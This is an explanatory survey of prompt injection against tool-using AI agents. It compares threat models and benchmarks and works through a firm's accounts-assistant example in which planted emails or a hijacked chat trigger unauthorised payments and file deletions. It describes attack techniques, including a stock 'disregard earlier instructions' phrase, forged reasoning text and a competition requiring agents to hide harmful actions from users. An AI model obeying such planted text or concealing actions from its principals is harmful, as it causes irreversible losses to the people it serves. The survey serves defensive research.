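# Prompt injection aimed at irreversible actions: threat models for attackers who control the user turn or tool observations

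## How agents act, and the two places an attacker's text can enter

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that the model will read while working, worded so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of those from the people it works for. When language models only answered questions, a successful attack produced a bad answer. Many models now run as agents that work in a loop, choosing calls to tools such as an email account or a payment service and reading what the tools return. Someone who steers an agent can make it pay out money or send a private file to a stranger, and there may be no way to get either back.

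### The agent loop

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the word "agent" has no settled definition. Agents nevertheless work in much the same way across products. In an example from *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's unread messages and draft a reply to each.

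1. Before any of this, the operator (whoever deploys the agent) has written standing instructions, the system prompt, and a list of the tools the agent may call, with the inputs that each tool accepts.
2. The user's request arrives. This message is the user turn.
3. The model reads both and proposes a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with. Here it asks for the unread messages.
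4. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, executes the call.
5. The tool returns a result, the tool observation. In this case it is the full text of the emails, whoever wrote them. The harness adds it to the end of everything the model has read and written so far.
6. The model reads the lengthened record and proposes the next call, perhaps one that saves a draft reply. The loop stops when the model's output contains no tool call, and the user then gets an answer.

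The model does not execute tool calls itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which Claude, the company's model, emits a structured request and either the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run it. Ordinary software can inspect the request before it runs and decline to run it, and much of the argument over defences concerns what should happen at that step.

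Users see little of the loop. Each conversation turn contains an inner loop of model output and tool calls, as the trade publication InfoQ (2026) explains in its summary of OpenAI's account of its coding agent Codex. An agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Each pass sends the accumulated history back to the model, so an email that came in with the second call is still in the input at the fortieth, unless the harness has trimmed it.

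### One sequence of tokens

A chat window displays a conversation as separate messages from separate speakers, but the model receives one continuous string of tokens, the word fragments it processes. That string holds the system prompt, the user turn, every tool observation and the model's own earlier output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces prompt injection to this fact.

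The provider's software inserts role tags into the string to mark which text comes from the system prompt, the user, the tools, the model's answers and its private reasoning. Outsiders cannot easily forge these tags. Ye and colleagues explain in a plain-language version of the paper that if a user types a tag into a hosted chat service, the provider breaks it up so that it reaches the model as ordinary characters. The tags also carry a ranking, which developers call the instruction hierarchy. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model may use tool output as information but should never follow instructions in it.

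Nothing in how the model is built enforces the ranking. The tags are tokens in the same string as everything else, and any influence they have on the output comes from training. An operating system, by contrast, stops a program from deleting a file it has no permission to delete, however the program words the request. A language model receives both the tag and the wording as input, and the wording can override the tag. In some setups the tags are also coarse. The code in Temporal's *Basic Agentic Loop with Claude and Tool Calling*, a guide for developers, adds tool results to the conversation history as a user message.

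Ye and colleagues measured how much the tags matter. They took neutral web text, wrapped identical passages in each of five role tags, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because only the tag varied, the classifier could learn only from its effect on the activations. They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With correct tags, it gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed every tag, and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation, including the reasoning, in user tags.

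That result concerns internal representations, but behaviour appears to follow them. In one test, the researchers submitted harmful requests together with forged text in the style of the target model's own reasoning, with one try per request. The attack succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time when another model reworded the same arguments to remove that style. In a second test, a coding agent read a web page with a planted command to upload a file of secrets. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded in 2% of cases where the classifier found the least confusion about roles and in 70% where it found the most. The rewording test is fairly good evidence of cause because it changes the style and measures the effect, while the upload test shows a correlation. The models date from 2025, and Ye and colleagues grant that leading closed models now mostly resist the forged-reasoning attack.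 They suspect that those models have learned to treat text resembling their own reasoning as suspicious, which would leave the underlying confusion in place.

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) raises a related doubt about training as a remedy. When a model learns to resist injections, it is unclear whether it has learned to tell the roles apart or has memorised the triggers in its training data. Only the ability to tell roles apart would carry over to new attacks.

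### Direct and indirect injection

Preamble privately reported the prompt injection flaw in GPT-3 to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, before the flaw had that name, according to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). In September of that year, Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted to GPT-3 for translation made the model do something other than translate. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

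Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. A careless program builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types, so a malicious visitor can type something the database will read as a command. Programmers largely know how to prevent this by passing the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that the data is never read as a command. Willison hoped for a language model with the same two inputs. A GPT-3 variant with separate fields for instructions and input already existed, but it remained open to the attack, and in April 2023 he added that the idea looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on the current architecture. The difficulty arises because the model receives instructions and data as a single token sequence.

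Early researchers assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied malicious users of applications built on GPT-3 and named two aims: goal hijacking, which replaces the task the application was built for, and prompt leaking, which extracts its hidden instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, then studied hostile text written by someone other than the user. They planted instructions in material that an application would later retrieve, and showed that the attack worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications built on GPT-4. The attacker needed no access to the victim's session. The text could be in a web page, an email, a code repository or, if the model accepts pictures, an image.

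Later authors trace the distinction between direct and indirect injection to these two papers. In direct injection the attacker's text arrives in the user turn, while in indirect injection the user is honest and the text arrives in a tool observation. A direct attack usually means a hostile user, but Greshake and colleagues described an exception in which an attacker's website slips hidden instructions into a snippet that a visitor copies and pastes into a chatbot as part of an honest question. They listed this as a way to deliver indirect injection because the user is a victim, but it is direct injection when sorted by channel. The case matters for defences that trust the user turn, because even an honest user's turn can contain an attacker's text.

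### How injection differs from jailbreaking

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce content that its maker trained it to withhold, such as instructions for synthesising a drug. People often confuse it with prompt injection, which Willison (2024) complained about. He defined jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines trusted and untrusted text (quoted in maxime.sh, *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). He argued that an attack is not prompt injection if trusted and untrusted text have not been combined.

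Others distinguish jailbreaking from injection by technique. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) defines jailbreaking as disguising a malicious prompt as a benign one, and injection as disguising user input as system-level instructions. This distinction fits the early examples better than the newer ones. He et al. describe an injection that was worded as routine company procedure, contained nothing resembling a system-level command, and got past a detector built to catch injections.

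Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap in the user turn. A user who imitates the operator's instructions to extract forbidden content is jailbreaking the model through direct injection. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as injection only when it impersonates a more privileged role in this way. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a vendor's post, two standard references class all jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection: the OWASP list of risks for language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks. A published figure for "prompt injection" may therefore cover either kind of attack.

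An instruction telling an agent to transfer £500 contains nothing that a filter for dangerous content would flag. Thousands of customers send such instructions every day, and whether one is an attack depends on who wrote it.

### Principals and unauthorised calls

Any account of these attacks therefore needs to define who may give the agent orders. A principal is a party whose instructions the agent may act on, meaning the operator or the user. Email senders, web page writers and companies that run tools are not principals, though their text can still properly affect what the agent does. He and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to read a page and to write to Alice if the page is in English and to Bob otherwise. The page's language determines which of them gets the message, but text on the page cannot authorize the agent to add Carol as a recipient.

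The tool calls that matter here are side-effecting calls, which change something outside the conversation, for example by sending a message, moving money or editing a record. Searching the user's own calendar is not side-effecting. The boundary can be hard to see, because a call that only opens a web address can carry private data out in the address itself. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers have built checks on links for this reason.

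An unauthorised call is a side-effecting call that no principal entitled to order it has ordered or permitted. The definition includes "entitled to order it" to cover direct injection. If a shop's support agent may refund up to £50 and a customer talks it into refunding £900, a principal did ask for the refund, but the operator never gave customers the power to order one that large. The test is usually simpler for indirect injection, because neither the operator nor the user asked for the call.

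Tools made prompt injection more dangerous because the agent acts with the user's own access. In September 2022 pranksters got a recruitment firm's Twitter bot to post absurd threats, which embarrassed the firm. An email agent that follows planted text can collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them, and its owner may not notice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which an attack generally had to trigger a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario the agent marked an email about a critical deadline as read and left it out of the summary the user had asked for. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants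 could keep trying. They could also read the conversation up to the point of injection and knew the exact call they had to trigger, which is more than most real attackers would know. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but every model in the competition failed at least some of the time, and one failure may be enough to cause permanent harm when the action can't be reversed.

The industry is working on defences at several layers, and people who build and study agents disagree about which layer to rely on most. Some rely on the model, arguing that training can teach it to refuse instructions from sources without authority. Others assume that the model will propose whatever call the attacker wants, and rely on software outside the model to block calls that break fixed rules. A third group sets the strictness of the control according to the action. They let the agent act freely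 when someone can restore the earlier state, and otherwise make it stop or wait for a person.

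## How the attacker is defined: channel, knowledge, attempts and goal

A claim that an agent resists prompt injection means little unless the reader knows what attacker the agent faced. A threat model is the set of assumptions about that attacker. For prompt injection, it specifies four things: which text the attacker controls, what the attacker knows about the agent, how many attempts the attacker gets, and what outcome counts as a success. Researchers make very different choices about these, so two published attack success rates may not be comparable.

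### From altered data to altered tool calls

In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) presented what they describe as the first framework to formalise the attack. They modelled an application that joins an instruction `s` to some data `x` and returns a language model's response, `f(s ⊕ x)`, where ⊕ joins two strings end to end. In their running example, a hiring manager's software asks the model whether the applicant's CV shows three years of experience with a programming library. The applicant adds text to the CV that makes the model answer yes. Liu and colleagues call the manager's question the target task and the applicant's aim the injected task. An attack, by their definition, modifies the data so that the application accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task.

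Under this definition, researchers can count successes by checking which task the application completed. But it excludes direct injection, because the attacker can alter the data but not the instruction. It also doesn't include tools, so the attacker can gain only a false answer.

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, give a notation that fits agents. At each step the agent `A` produces a tool call `T` from four inputs:

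`T = A(I_sys, I_u, H, C)`

- `I_sys` is the operator's system prompt.
- `I_u` is the user's request.
- `H` is the history of earlier calls and their results.
- `C` is the context, meaning outside text such as a web page or an email that the agent has retrieved.

The output `T` is empty if the agent calls no tool. An attacker adds some text `d` to one of the inputs. Direct injection changes the request, and indirect injection changes the context:

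- Direct: `T = A(I_sys, I_u ⊕ d, H, C)`
- Indirect: `T = A(I_sys, I_u, H, C ⊕ d)`

Ying and colleagues treat direct injection as a case where `C` is empty. In practice, an attacker who controls the user turn can also use whatever the agent reads later. In both cases, the attacker aims to cause an unauthorised tool call.

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines indirect injection without reference to the attacker's goal. It compares the clean trace τ, the record of an agent's actions and observations when every observation is benign, with τ′, the trace for the same request when one observation contains injected instructions. An injection has occurred if the actions or the observations diverge, written Δ(τ, τ′) > 0.

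This definition has the advantage of not requiring a list of the attacker's possible goals beforehand, but taken literally it is too broad. The planted text changes an observation even if the agent ignores it, and an agent that stops to warn its user also departs from the clean trace. Two clean runs can differ as well, because language models sample their output with some randomness. When He and colleagues re-executed agents to find out what had caused a call, they saw harmless differences in planning accumulate from step to step. For their reported success rates, Wen and colleagues count the cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

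### Two test environments

Many of the numbers in this field come from two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo.

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, paired 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Each request leads the agent to read something an outsider could have edited, such as a product review. The researchers simulate the tools by giving the model a ready-made tool result that contains the attacker's instruction. Thirty of the instructions aim at direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a front door, and succeed if the agent calls the harmful tool next. The other 32 aim to steal data, and succeed only if the agent fetches the data and then sends it to the attacker. Against an agent built on GPT-4, 24% of attacks succeeded, rising to 47% when the researchers added a stock phrase telling it to disregard earlier instructions.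 Without that phrase, the agent sent private data to the attacker in 97.7% of the cases where it had fetched it.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a more realistic environment, with a simulated office suite, Slack workspace, travel agency and bank. Sending an email or making a payment changes the records that later tool calls read. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, paired within each setting to give 629 cases. In one banking pair, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. Ordinary code checks the records afterwards to determine who succeeded. The researchers chose not to use a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

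They also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often try to follow the injected instruction but fail to carry it out, which can make an incompetent agent look secure. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo checks for this by also running each attacker goal as an ordinary user request, to see whether the agent can do it at all. The same paper puts the number of pairings at more than 900. AgentDojo remains in regular use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, applies it to 13 models from six providers.

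### Channel

Most threat models let the attacker write only to tool observations, but they differ in how much access they allow. He and colleagues let the attacker plant text in any observation, at several steps if needed. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the attacker replace the whole content of one data source. Zhan and colleagues point out that some sources are harder to reach than others, since anyone can post a product review but few people can edit a shared note.

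*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers both channels. The attacker can alter an honest user's prompt, for instance by running a prompt-writing service the user relies on or by intercepting the message. The attacker can also add malicious tools to the agent's toolkit through a third-party marketplace, which makes the attack considerably easier than having to work with the tools already there.

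Real deployments sometimes mix outside text into the user turn. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran the agent OpenClaw on a real virtual machine, with test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. In the group-chat cases, an unverified member addressed the agent by name and gave it a harmful order. Zhao and colleagues classify such messages as untrusted context, even when the software passes them to the model in a role that carries authority. These attacks succeeded with all five models tested, while success across the whole benchmark ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%. However, they made up only 15 of the 169 cases, and the result may depend as much on how OpenClaw labels chat messages as on the models.

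The channel probably affects success a good deal, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Ying and colleagues found that, against an undefended agent, a plainly appended instruction succeeded in 97% of direct attacks and 2.8% of indirect ones. But their direct attacks used seven language-processing tasks from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, and their indirect attacks used AgentDojo, so the difference in tasks could explain much of the gap. Changing the wording to present the planted instruction as an important message raised indirect success to 45%.

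### Knowledge

He et al. describe two attackers at opposite ends of the range. Their "realistic" attacker does not know how the agent works, what defence protects it or what the user has asked for, and cannot watch the session, so has to write text that works against many agents and tasks. Their "adaptive" attacker knows the agent, the defence and the user's exact request, and sees all inputs and outputs, including the defence's reactions. They consider this second attacker unlikely in the real world and include it as a stress test.

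Whether the attacker adapts to the defence can change how defences rank. In the paper that proposes it, AttriGuard let no attacks through when the attack text was fixed, but let through 6.6% when an adaptive attacker targeted an agent running Gemini 2.5. Other defences that had done well against fixed text let through between 29.5% and 82% of adaptive attacks.

In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) describes an attacker between those extremes, who knows the tools' names and the agent's general behaviour but not the defence. Such knowledge may help little, since Debenedetti and colleagues found that facts about the system or the victim, such as the user's name, helped attackers only marginally, at least against the models of 2024.

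White-box attackers know the most, because they have the model's weights. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tested a defence that subtracts a fixed pattern from a model's internal activations wherever the model reads tool output. The strongest attacker received the exact pattern and used it to calculate which changes to the text would work best, but compromised at most 2 of 52 runs. A black-box attacker who kept rephrasing the request and watching the output succeeded in 3 of 18. The samples are small and differ from each other, but they suggest that access to a model's internals does not always work better than repeated rewording.

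Liu and colleagues give a reason for papers to assume different levels of attacker knowledge. An attack is more significant if it works with little knowledge, and a defence is more significant if it holds against an attacker who knows a lot. For a defence meant to prevent permanent losses, the result against a well-informed attacker is therefore more useful.

### Attempts and feedback

A fixed attack text gives the attacker one try per case. Debenedetti and colleagues also allow for an attacker with several texts, and count a case as lost if any of them works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 1% of the time then has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Real attempts are not independent, because near-copies of a failed text are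 likely to fail too, and an attacker who learns from failures will improve.

Chen and colleagues' attacker learns from earlier attempts, as the entrants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition could. The attacker plants a text, observes the agent's visible actions, then revises the text and tries again until the attack works or the budget runs out. Whether this is realistic depends on where the feedback comes from. A stranger normally can't watch someone else's session, as He and colleagues note of their realistic attacker, but may be able to practise on their own copy of the same product.

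One planted text can also give the attacker several chances within a single run, because it stays in the history `H`. Wen and colleagues tested undefended agents in AgentDojo. In tasks that took four rounds of tool use, text planted in the first round succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 15% for the second and 6% for the third. Early text has more decisions left to influence, which fits their explanation, but tasks that expose the agent to outside text early may also differ in other ways.

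### Goal

He et al. divide attacks into control-flow and data-flow attacks. In a control-flow attack, the attacker must get the agent to call a tool that the user's task did not need, as when a request to summarise emails ends in a money transfer. In a data-flow attack, the task already needs the tool and the attacker changes the arguments, for example by replacing the text the agent was about to publish. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, make the same division but call the two types function hijacking and argument hijacking. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to delete a temporary folder and the agent deletes a system directory.

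Data-flow attacks are harder to stop, because restricting the agent to the tools it needs does not help. They are also tested less than they should be. In InjecAgent, the attacker always wants a different tool from the one the user's request needs, so its cases are control-flow attacks. Gong and Deng report that PlanGuard cut attack success on InjecAgent from 72.8% to zero, which is good evidence about control-flow attacks but very little about data-flow attacks.

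Russinovich ranks the outcomes by severity:

1. Tool hijack: the agent calls a tool of the attacker's choosing with content of the attacker's choosing.
2. Parameter manipulation: the agent calls the legitimate tool, but with attacker-chosen content in an argument the attacker targeted.
3. Contamination: injected text leaks into some other legitimate call that the attacker did not target.

Russinovich reports contamination but never counts it as a compromise. The ranking is based on how much control the attacker gains, which may not match the damage. A changed account number in a legitimate payment can do far more damage than a hijacked call that creates a calendar entry.

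Anyone scoring a test has to check the tool call's arguments for the same reason. Shaw scored 258 recorded attack runs in two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's chosen tool counted as a success, but 1.2% when the call also had to contain the attacker's arguments. In most of the apparent successes, the agent had used the tool for the user's own task.

Testers can also mistake an accident for an attack, so Zhao and colleagues require both that the planted content affected what the agent did and that the attacker's goal came about. Shaw adds concealment to the attacker's aims, since a user who notices at once can react, though that may still be too late if the action is irreversible.

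An attack's success also depends on how alarming its goal looks. Gong and Deng ran InjecAgent on a DeepSeek model whose system prompt told it to obey any command it found in a tool result. Even so, direct-harm attacks succeeded only 57% of the time, compared with 89% for data theft. They suggest that safety training makes the model less likely to use tools that move money or open locks than to search someone's email, which looks harmless. If they are right, models already resist some irreversible actions better than others, and they resist disclosure least.

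### What the threat models rule out

Every threat model also limits what the attacker can do. Liu and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the model. Ying and colleagues rule out changes to the agent, the system prompt, the tools and the environment the tools run in, and Wen and colleagues assume that tools execute correctly. Shaw also assumes that the defence runs as designed. These assumptions matter a great deal when the defence is a program that checks each call. If an attacker has altered the payment tool's code, the checker can approve one account number while the money goes to another.

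Two of the papers relax these limits. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark can add tools, and four of the cases in LivePI involve a repository containing harmful code that the agent may install or run. Once that code runs, it does the damage itself, so the attack doesn't depend on persuading the model at every step.

Some papers also exclude certain harms. He and colleagues exclude attacks that only change what the agent writes, such as a biased review, and Gong and Deng consider only tool actions because they see a much higher risk of irreversible damage there. He and colleagues also exclude cases where the user lets outside text decide what the agent does, for example by asking it to complete a to-do list that a stranger can edit. Russinovich also excludes this kind of delegation, because obeying the text is arguably what the user asked for.

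### Eight threat models compared

The table sets out the attacker in eight of these papers. Where a paper describes several attackers, the row names the one shown.

| Threat model | Channel | Knowledge | Attempts | Honest user? | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Data the application processes | No internal details | Prepared text | Yes | Application completes the attacker's task |
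| Zhang and colleagues | User turn or tool observation, plus added tools | Attack tools in full; model unknown | Prepared text | Not necessarily; the attacker can alter the request | Agent uses all the attack tools |
| Ying and colleagues | User turn or outside context | Not specified | Prepared text | Only in indirect injection | Unauthorised tool call |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Chosen places in tool observations | Varies; can include the user's name and the tool list | One text, or the best of several | Yes | Code checks the records after the run |
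| Shaw, static attacker | Emails, files and database cells | Tool names, but not the defence | Prepared text | Yes | An executed call matches on tool and arguments |
| Chen and colleagues | One data source, replaced entirely | Visible outputs, no internals | Repeated, with feedback | Yes | Target call occurs at any step |
| He and colleagues, adaptive attacker | Any tool observation | Agent, defence and task in full | Repeated, with feedback | Yes | Required calls occur, checked against the final state where feasible |
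| Russinovich, white-box attacker | Tool observations | Model weights and the exact defence | Search guided by the model's internals | Yes | Attacker's call or argument goes through; contamination excluded |

Six of the eight assume an honest user and an unaltered request, so the research covers indirect injection much more thoroughly than direct injection. None of the tests of success depends on whether the damage can be undone, so creating an unwanted draft and emptying a bank account can each count as one successful attack.

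### A definition for irreversible actions

A stricter test combines parts of these definitions with the idea of an action that cannot be undone. None of the eight papers uses it:

**The attacker wins if, at some step of the run, the agent's software executes a call that is both unauthorised and irreversible.**

In the notation above, let `U(T) = 1` if the call `T` is unauthorised. Let `R(T) = 1` if the party that made the call cannot restore the state that existed before it. Every disclosure to outsiders meets this second condition. The attacker wins if the run contains an executed call with `U(T) = 1` and `R(T) = 1`.

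Under this definition the harmful call must execute, so the attacker gains nothing if the model proposes the call and a check blocks it, even if the planted text took over the model completely. An unauthorised change that someone can reverse does not count as a win either, though it would count as a divergence in Wen and colleagues' sense. Data theft counts once the data leaves, so reading a private file is not enough.

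An attacker can cause harm without getting the exact result they wanted. If planted text confuses an agent into deleting the wrong folder, the owner still loses the folder. An agent could also delete it by mistake without any attack, so a researcher measuring attacks needs Zhao and colleagues' extra condition that the planted text affected the run. The cause matters less to an owner deciding which calls to block.

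The definition applies to one call at a time, so it can fail to cover a loss that builds up through many small, permitted calls. It also excludes harm done through words alone, such as a misleading summary.

### A worked example: the accounts assistant

Suppose a firm runs an accounts assistant with four tools: `read_email`, `list_invoices`, `send_payment` and `delete_file`. The system prompt lets clerks have listed invoices paid to the suppliers that issued them, and allows only the finance manager to order deletions. Payments go through immediately and the firm cannot recall them. Deleted files have no backup. A clerk asks the agent to pay one invoice for £2,400. With no attacker involved, the run goes like this:

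1. `list_invoices` returns the supplier's name and the amount due.
2. `read_email` returns the supplier's message, which contains its account number.
3. `send_payment` sends £2,400 to that account.
4. The agent tells the clerk that it has paid the invoice.

**Direct attack.** The attacker has got into the clerk's chat session and adds a fake order from the finance director to the request. The order is for a further payment of £9,000 to an account that matches no invoice. The agent pays the invoice and then calls `send_payment` again. The second payment is unauthorised because the operator never allowed anyone to order payments through the user turn without an invoice, so it would be unauthorised even if a dishonest clerk had typed the text. Both payments use the same tool, so limiting the agent to the tools it needs for the job would not prevent the loss.

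**Indirect control-flow attack.** The clerk's request is genuine, but the attacker has sent the accounts inbox an email that describes deleting the folder of past invoices as a routine step after each payment. The agent reads the email at step 2, pays the right supplier and then calls `delete_file`, a tool the task never needed. The software could have prevented the deletion by withholding `delete_file` from the start.

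In an **indirect data-flow attack**, the attacker sends an email in the supplier's name with a different account number and a plausible explanation for the change. The agent calls the same tools in the same order and pays the same amount as in an honest run, and only the account number in `send_payment` differs. A scoring method that checks only tool names could not distinguish the two runs, which is the error Shaw measured.

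The data-flow case also shows why it can be hard to say what a principal has authorised. The agent has to get the account number from somewhere, and its job includes taking facts from emails. The clerk authorised a payment to the supplier, so a payment to anyone else is unauthorised, even though the email led the agent to make it. If the clerk had told the agent to pay whatever account the email gave, He and colleagues would treat this as delegation and leave it outside their threat model, although the firm would still have lost £2,400.

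## What makes a tool call irreversible, and what attackers have tried

Whether a loss can be reversed depends on what the owner can still do after the tool call has run, far more than on how the attacker caused it. In the last example, the same false account number would do no lasting harm if the bank held payments overnight and let the firm cancel the £2,400 transfer.

### Restoring the earlier state

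Planning, the branch of AI that studies how to choose sequences of actions, supplies a simple definition. An action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the state before it. Write `s` for that state, `a` for the action and `a(s)` for the state it produces. Then `a` is reversible in `s` if there are actions `b₁, …, bₙ` such that:

`bₙ(… b₁(a(s)) …) = s`

Under this definition, whether an action is reversible depends on the state in which it is taken. A `delete_file` call, for example, is reversible only if the firm has a current backup. Reversibility also depends on who is trying to undo the action. A bank can sometimes recall a payment that its customer can't, which is why the definition refers to the party that took the action.

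Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply the idea to language-model agents. They study users who change their minds while an agent is working, and by "injection" they mean such a change of mind, not an attack. But an owner who discovers an attack has much the same problem, because the agent has already acted and someone has to repair the result. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes:

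- **Idempotent:** the action changes nothing outside the agent, as when it reads a file.
- **Reversible:** an exact inverse exists. Deleting a newly created file undoes its creation.
- **Compensable:** no exact inverse exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable state. A traveller can cancel a ticket for a fee.
- **Irreversible:** no compensation exists, or it costs too much. Their examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

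"Read-only" would describe the first class better than "idempotent", which normally means that repeating an action has no further effect and so also covers deleting a file. Zhai and colleagues leave time and computing costs out of the state. Otherwise no action would count as reversible, because the time spent undoing it can't be recovered.

They argue that a better model or planner cannot reduce the cost of undoing a compensable action or make an irreversible one reversible, which follows directly from how they define the classes. The owner can therefore reduce the cost only by changing the tools or the order of work, for instance by adding a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

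They also define a reversibility ratio for a task `T`:

`ρ(T) = (idempotent and reversible tools) / (all tools available for T)`

The accounts assistant has two tools that only read and two that can do permanent damage, so its ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. If the firm starts keeping full backups, `delete_file` becomes reversible and the ratio rises to 0.75. The assistant can still empty the bank account, but the ratio doesn't reflect how serious that is, because it counts tools without weighing the damage each can do.

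Zhai and colleagues overstate what the ratio shows when they infer that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* actions that can't be fully undone. That is true only if the agent uses its compensable and irreversible tools at least as often as their share of the toolkit. The honest run in the accounts example had three calls, one of them a payment, where the formula predicts at least 1.5. An agent that reads forty emails before paying one invoice would fall much further below the prediction.

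Their experiment tested repair with simulated tools and a DeepSeek model. They revised the user's request so that it contradicted a compensable action the agent had already taken. One method went back only to the earliest conflicting action and scored 3.07 out of 5 for how well its results matched the revised request. Starting over scored 3.17 but discarded 11.4 completed steps per run, compared with 0.8 for the first method. An agent that knew about the revision from the beginning scored 3.79. Repair therefore left a worse result than getting the action right the first time, though another language model did the scoring, and some of the gap may come from the agent's weakness at replanning.

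### Refunds and hostile recipients

Compensating for an action often requires someone else's cooperation. A supplier that receives £9,000 by mistake will probably return it to keep the customer, but an attacker will not. A tool whose mistakes seem fixable in ordinary use may therefore be irreversible under attack, and operators who classify tools by their everyday failures will underestimate the risk.

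Under the strict test for a successful attack, a compensable call still counts as irreversible, because a partial refund does not return the firm to where it was. But an owner deciding how much to spend on defence will care a great deal whether the firm loses a cancellation fee or the whole payment.

### Why disclosure is irreversible

Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it does nothing if the email gave the firm's customer list to a stranger.

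The firm still has its list after such a disclosure, and comparing its files before and after would show nothing missing. But an outsider now knows what was disclosed, and the firm cannot make them forget it. A firm can compensate for some leaks, for example by replacing a leaked password so that the old one is worthless, but it cannot replace a customer's medical history. A call to the same email tool can therefore be harmless or irreversible, depending on the recipient and the contents.

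### Severity is a separate scale

In March 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks published a study of prompt injections on live websites, ranked by the harm the attacker intended. The company rated nonsense output as low severity, unauthorised payments as high, and data destruction, leaks of sensitive information and attempts to crash the system as critical.

This scale is a reasonable measure of severity, meaning how much an owner could lose, but it does not measure reversibility, meaning how much they could recover if they noticed the action later. It ranks a server crash above a payment that the victim may never recover, even though an operator can usually restart the server. A thank-you note sent to the wrong person is irreversible but hardly matters. Deleting a company's database is catastrophic without a backup, but with one it perhaps causes only a few hours of disruption.

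### What detection after the fact can recover

Suppose the direct attack on the accounts assistant succeeds and the agent sends £9,000 to the attacker. The firm reviews all payments the next morning and spots 95% of the unauthorised ones. If the bank holds payments for a day and lets the firm cancel them, the firm loses the money only in the 5% of cases that the review misses, so its average loss per successful attack is £450. If payments go through immediately, the firm loses £9,000 each time, however good the review is.

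The expected loss from one attempt is:

`E = q × L × (1 − d × r)`

Here `q` is the chance that the unauthorised call executes, `L` is the damage it does, `d` is the chance that the owner detects it in time, and `r` is the share of the damage the owner can then recover. For a fully reversible action, `r` is 1, so better detection reduces the loss. For an irreversible action with no compensation, `r` is 0, so detection has no effect on the loss. The owner can then reduce the loss only by lowering `q`, by stopping the call before it runs, or by limiting `L`, for example with a cap on payments.

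Repeated attempts make the difference larger. Say the attacker sends 100 emails, each with an independent 1% chance of causing the £9,000 payment. On average one succeeds, and with cancellable payments the expected loss is still only £450. With immediate payments, if the firm notices the first loss at once and switches the agent off, the 63% chance of at least one success calculated earlier gives an expected loss of about £5,700. To bring that down to £450 by prevention alone, the firm would have to cut the success rate per attempt from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000.

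Detection stops the second payment and may show how the attacker got in, but it cannot protect the first £9,000. A defence that protects that money has to act before the agent's software executes the call, and it has to work every time, because the attacker needs only one success.

An action can also become irreversible over time, as when a bank releases a held payment or a new backup overwrites an old one. An attacker who hides the action until then prevents the victim from undoing it. A real attacker would therefore benefit from the concealment that Dziemian and colleagues required in their competition.

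### The main targets

The table lists the main kinds of call that an attacker might want, with what the owner can usually restore and what remains lost.

| Target | What the owner can usually restore | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
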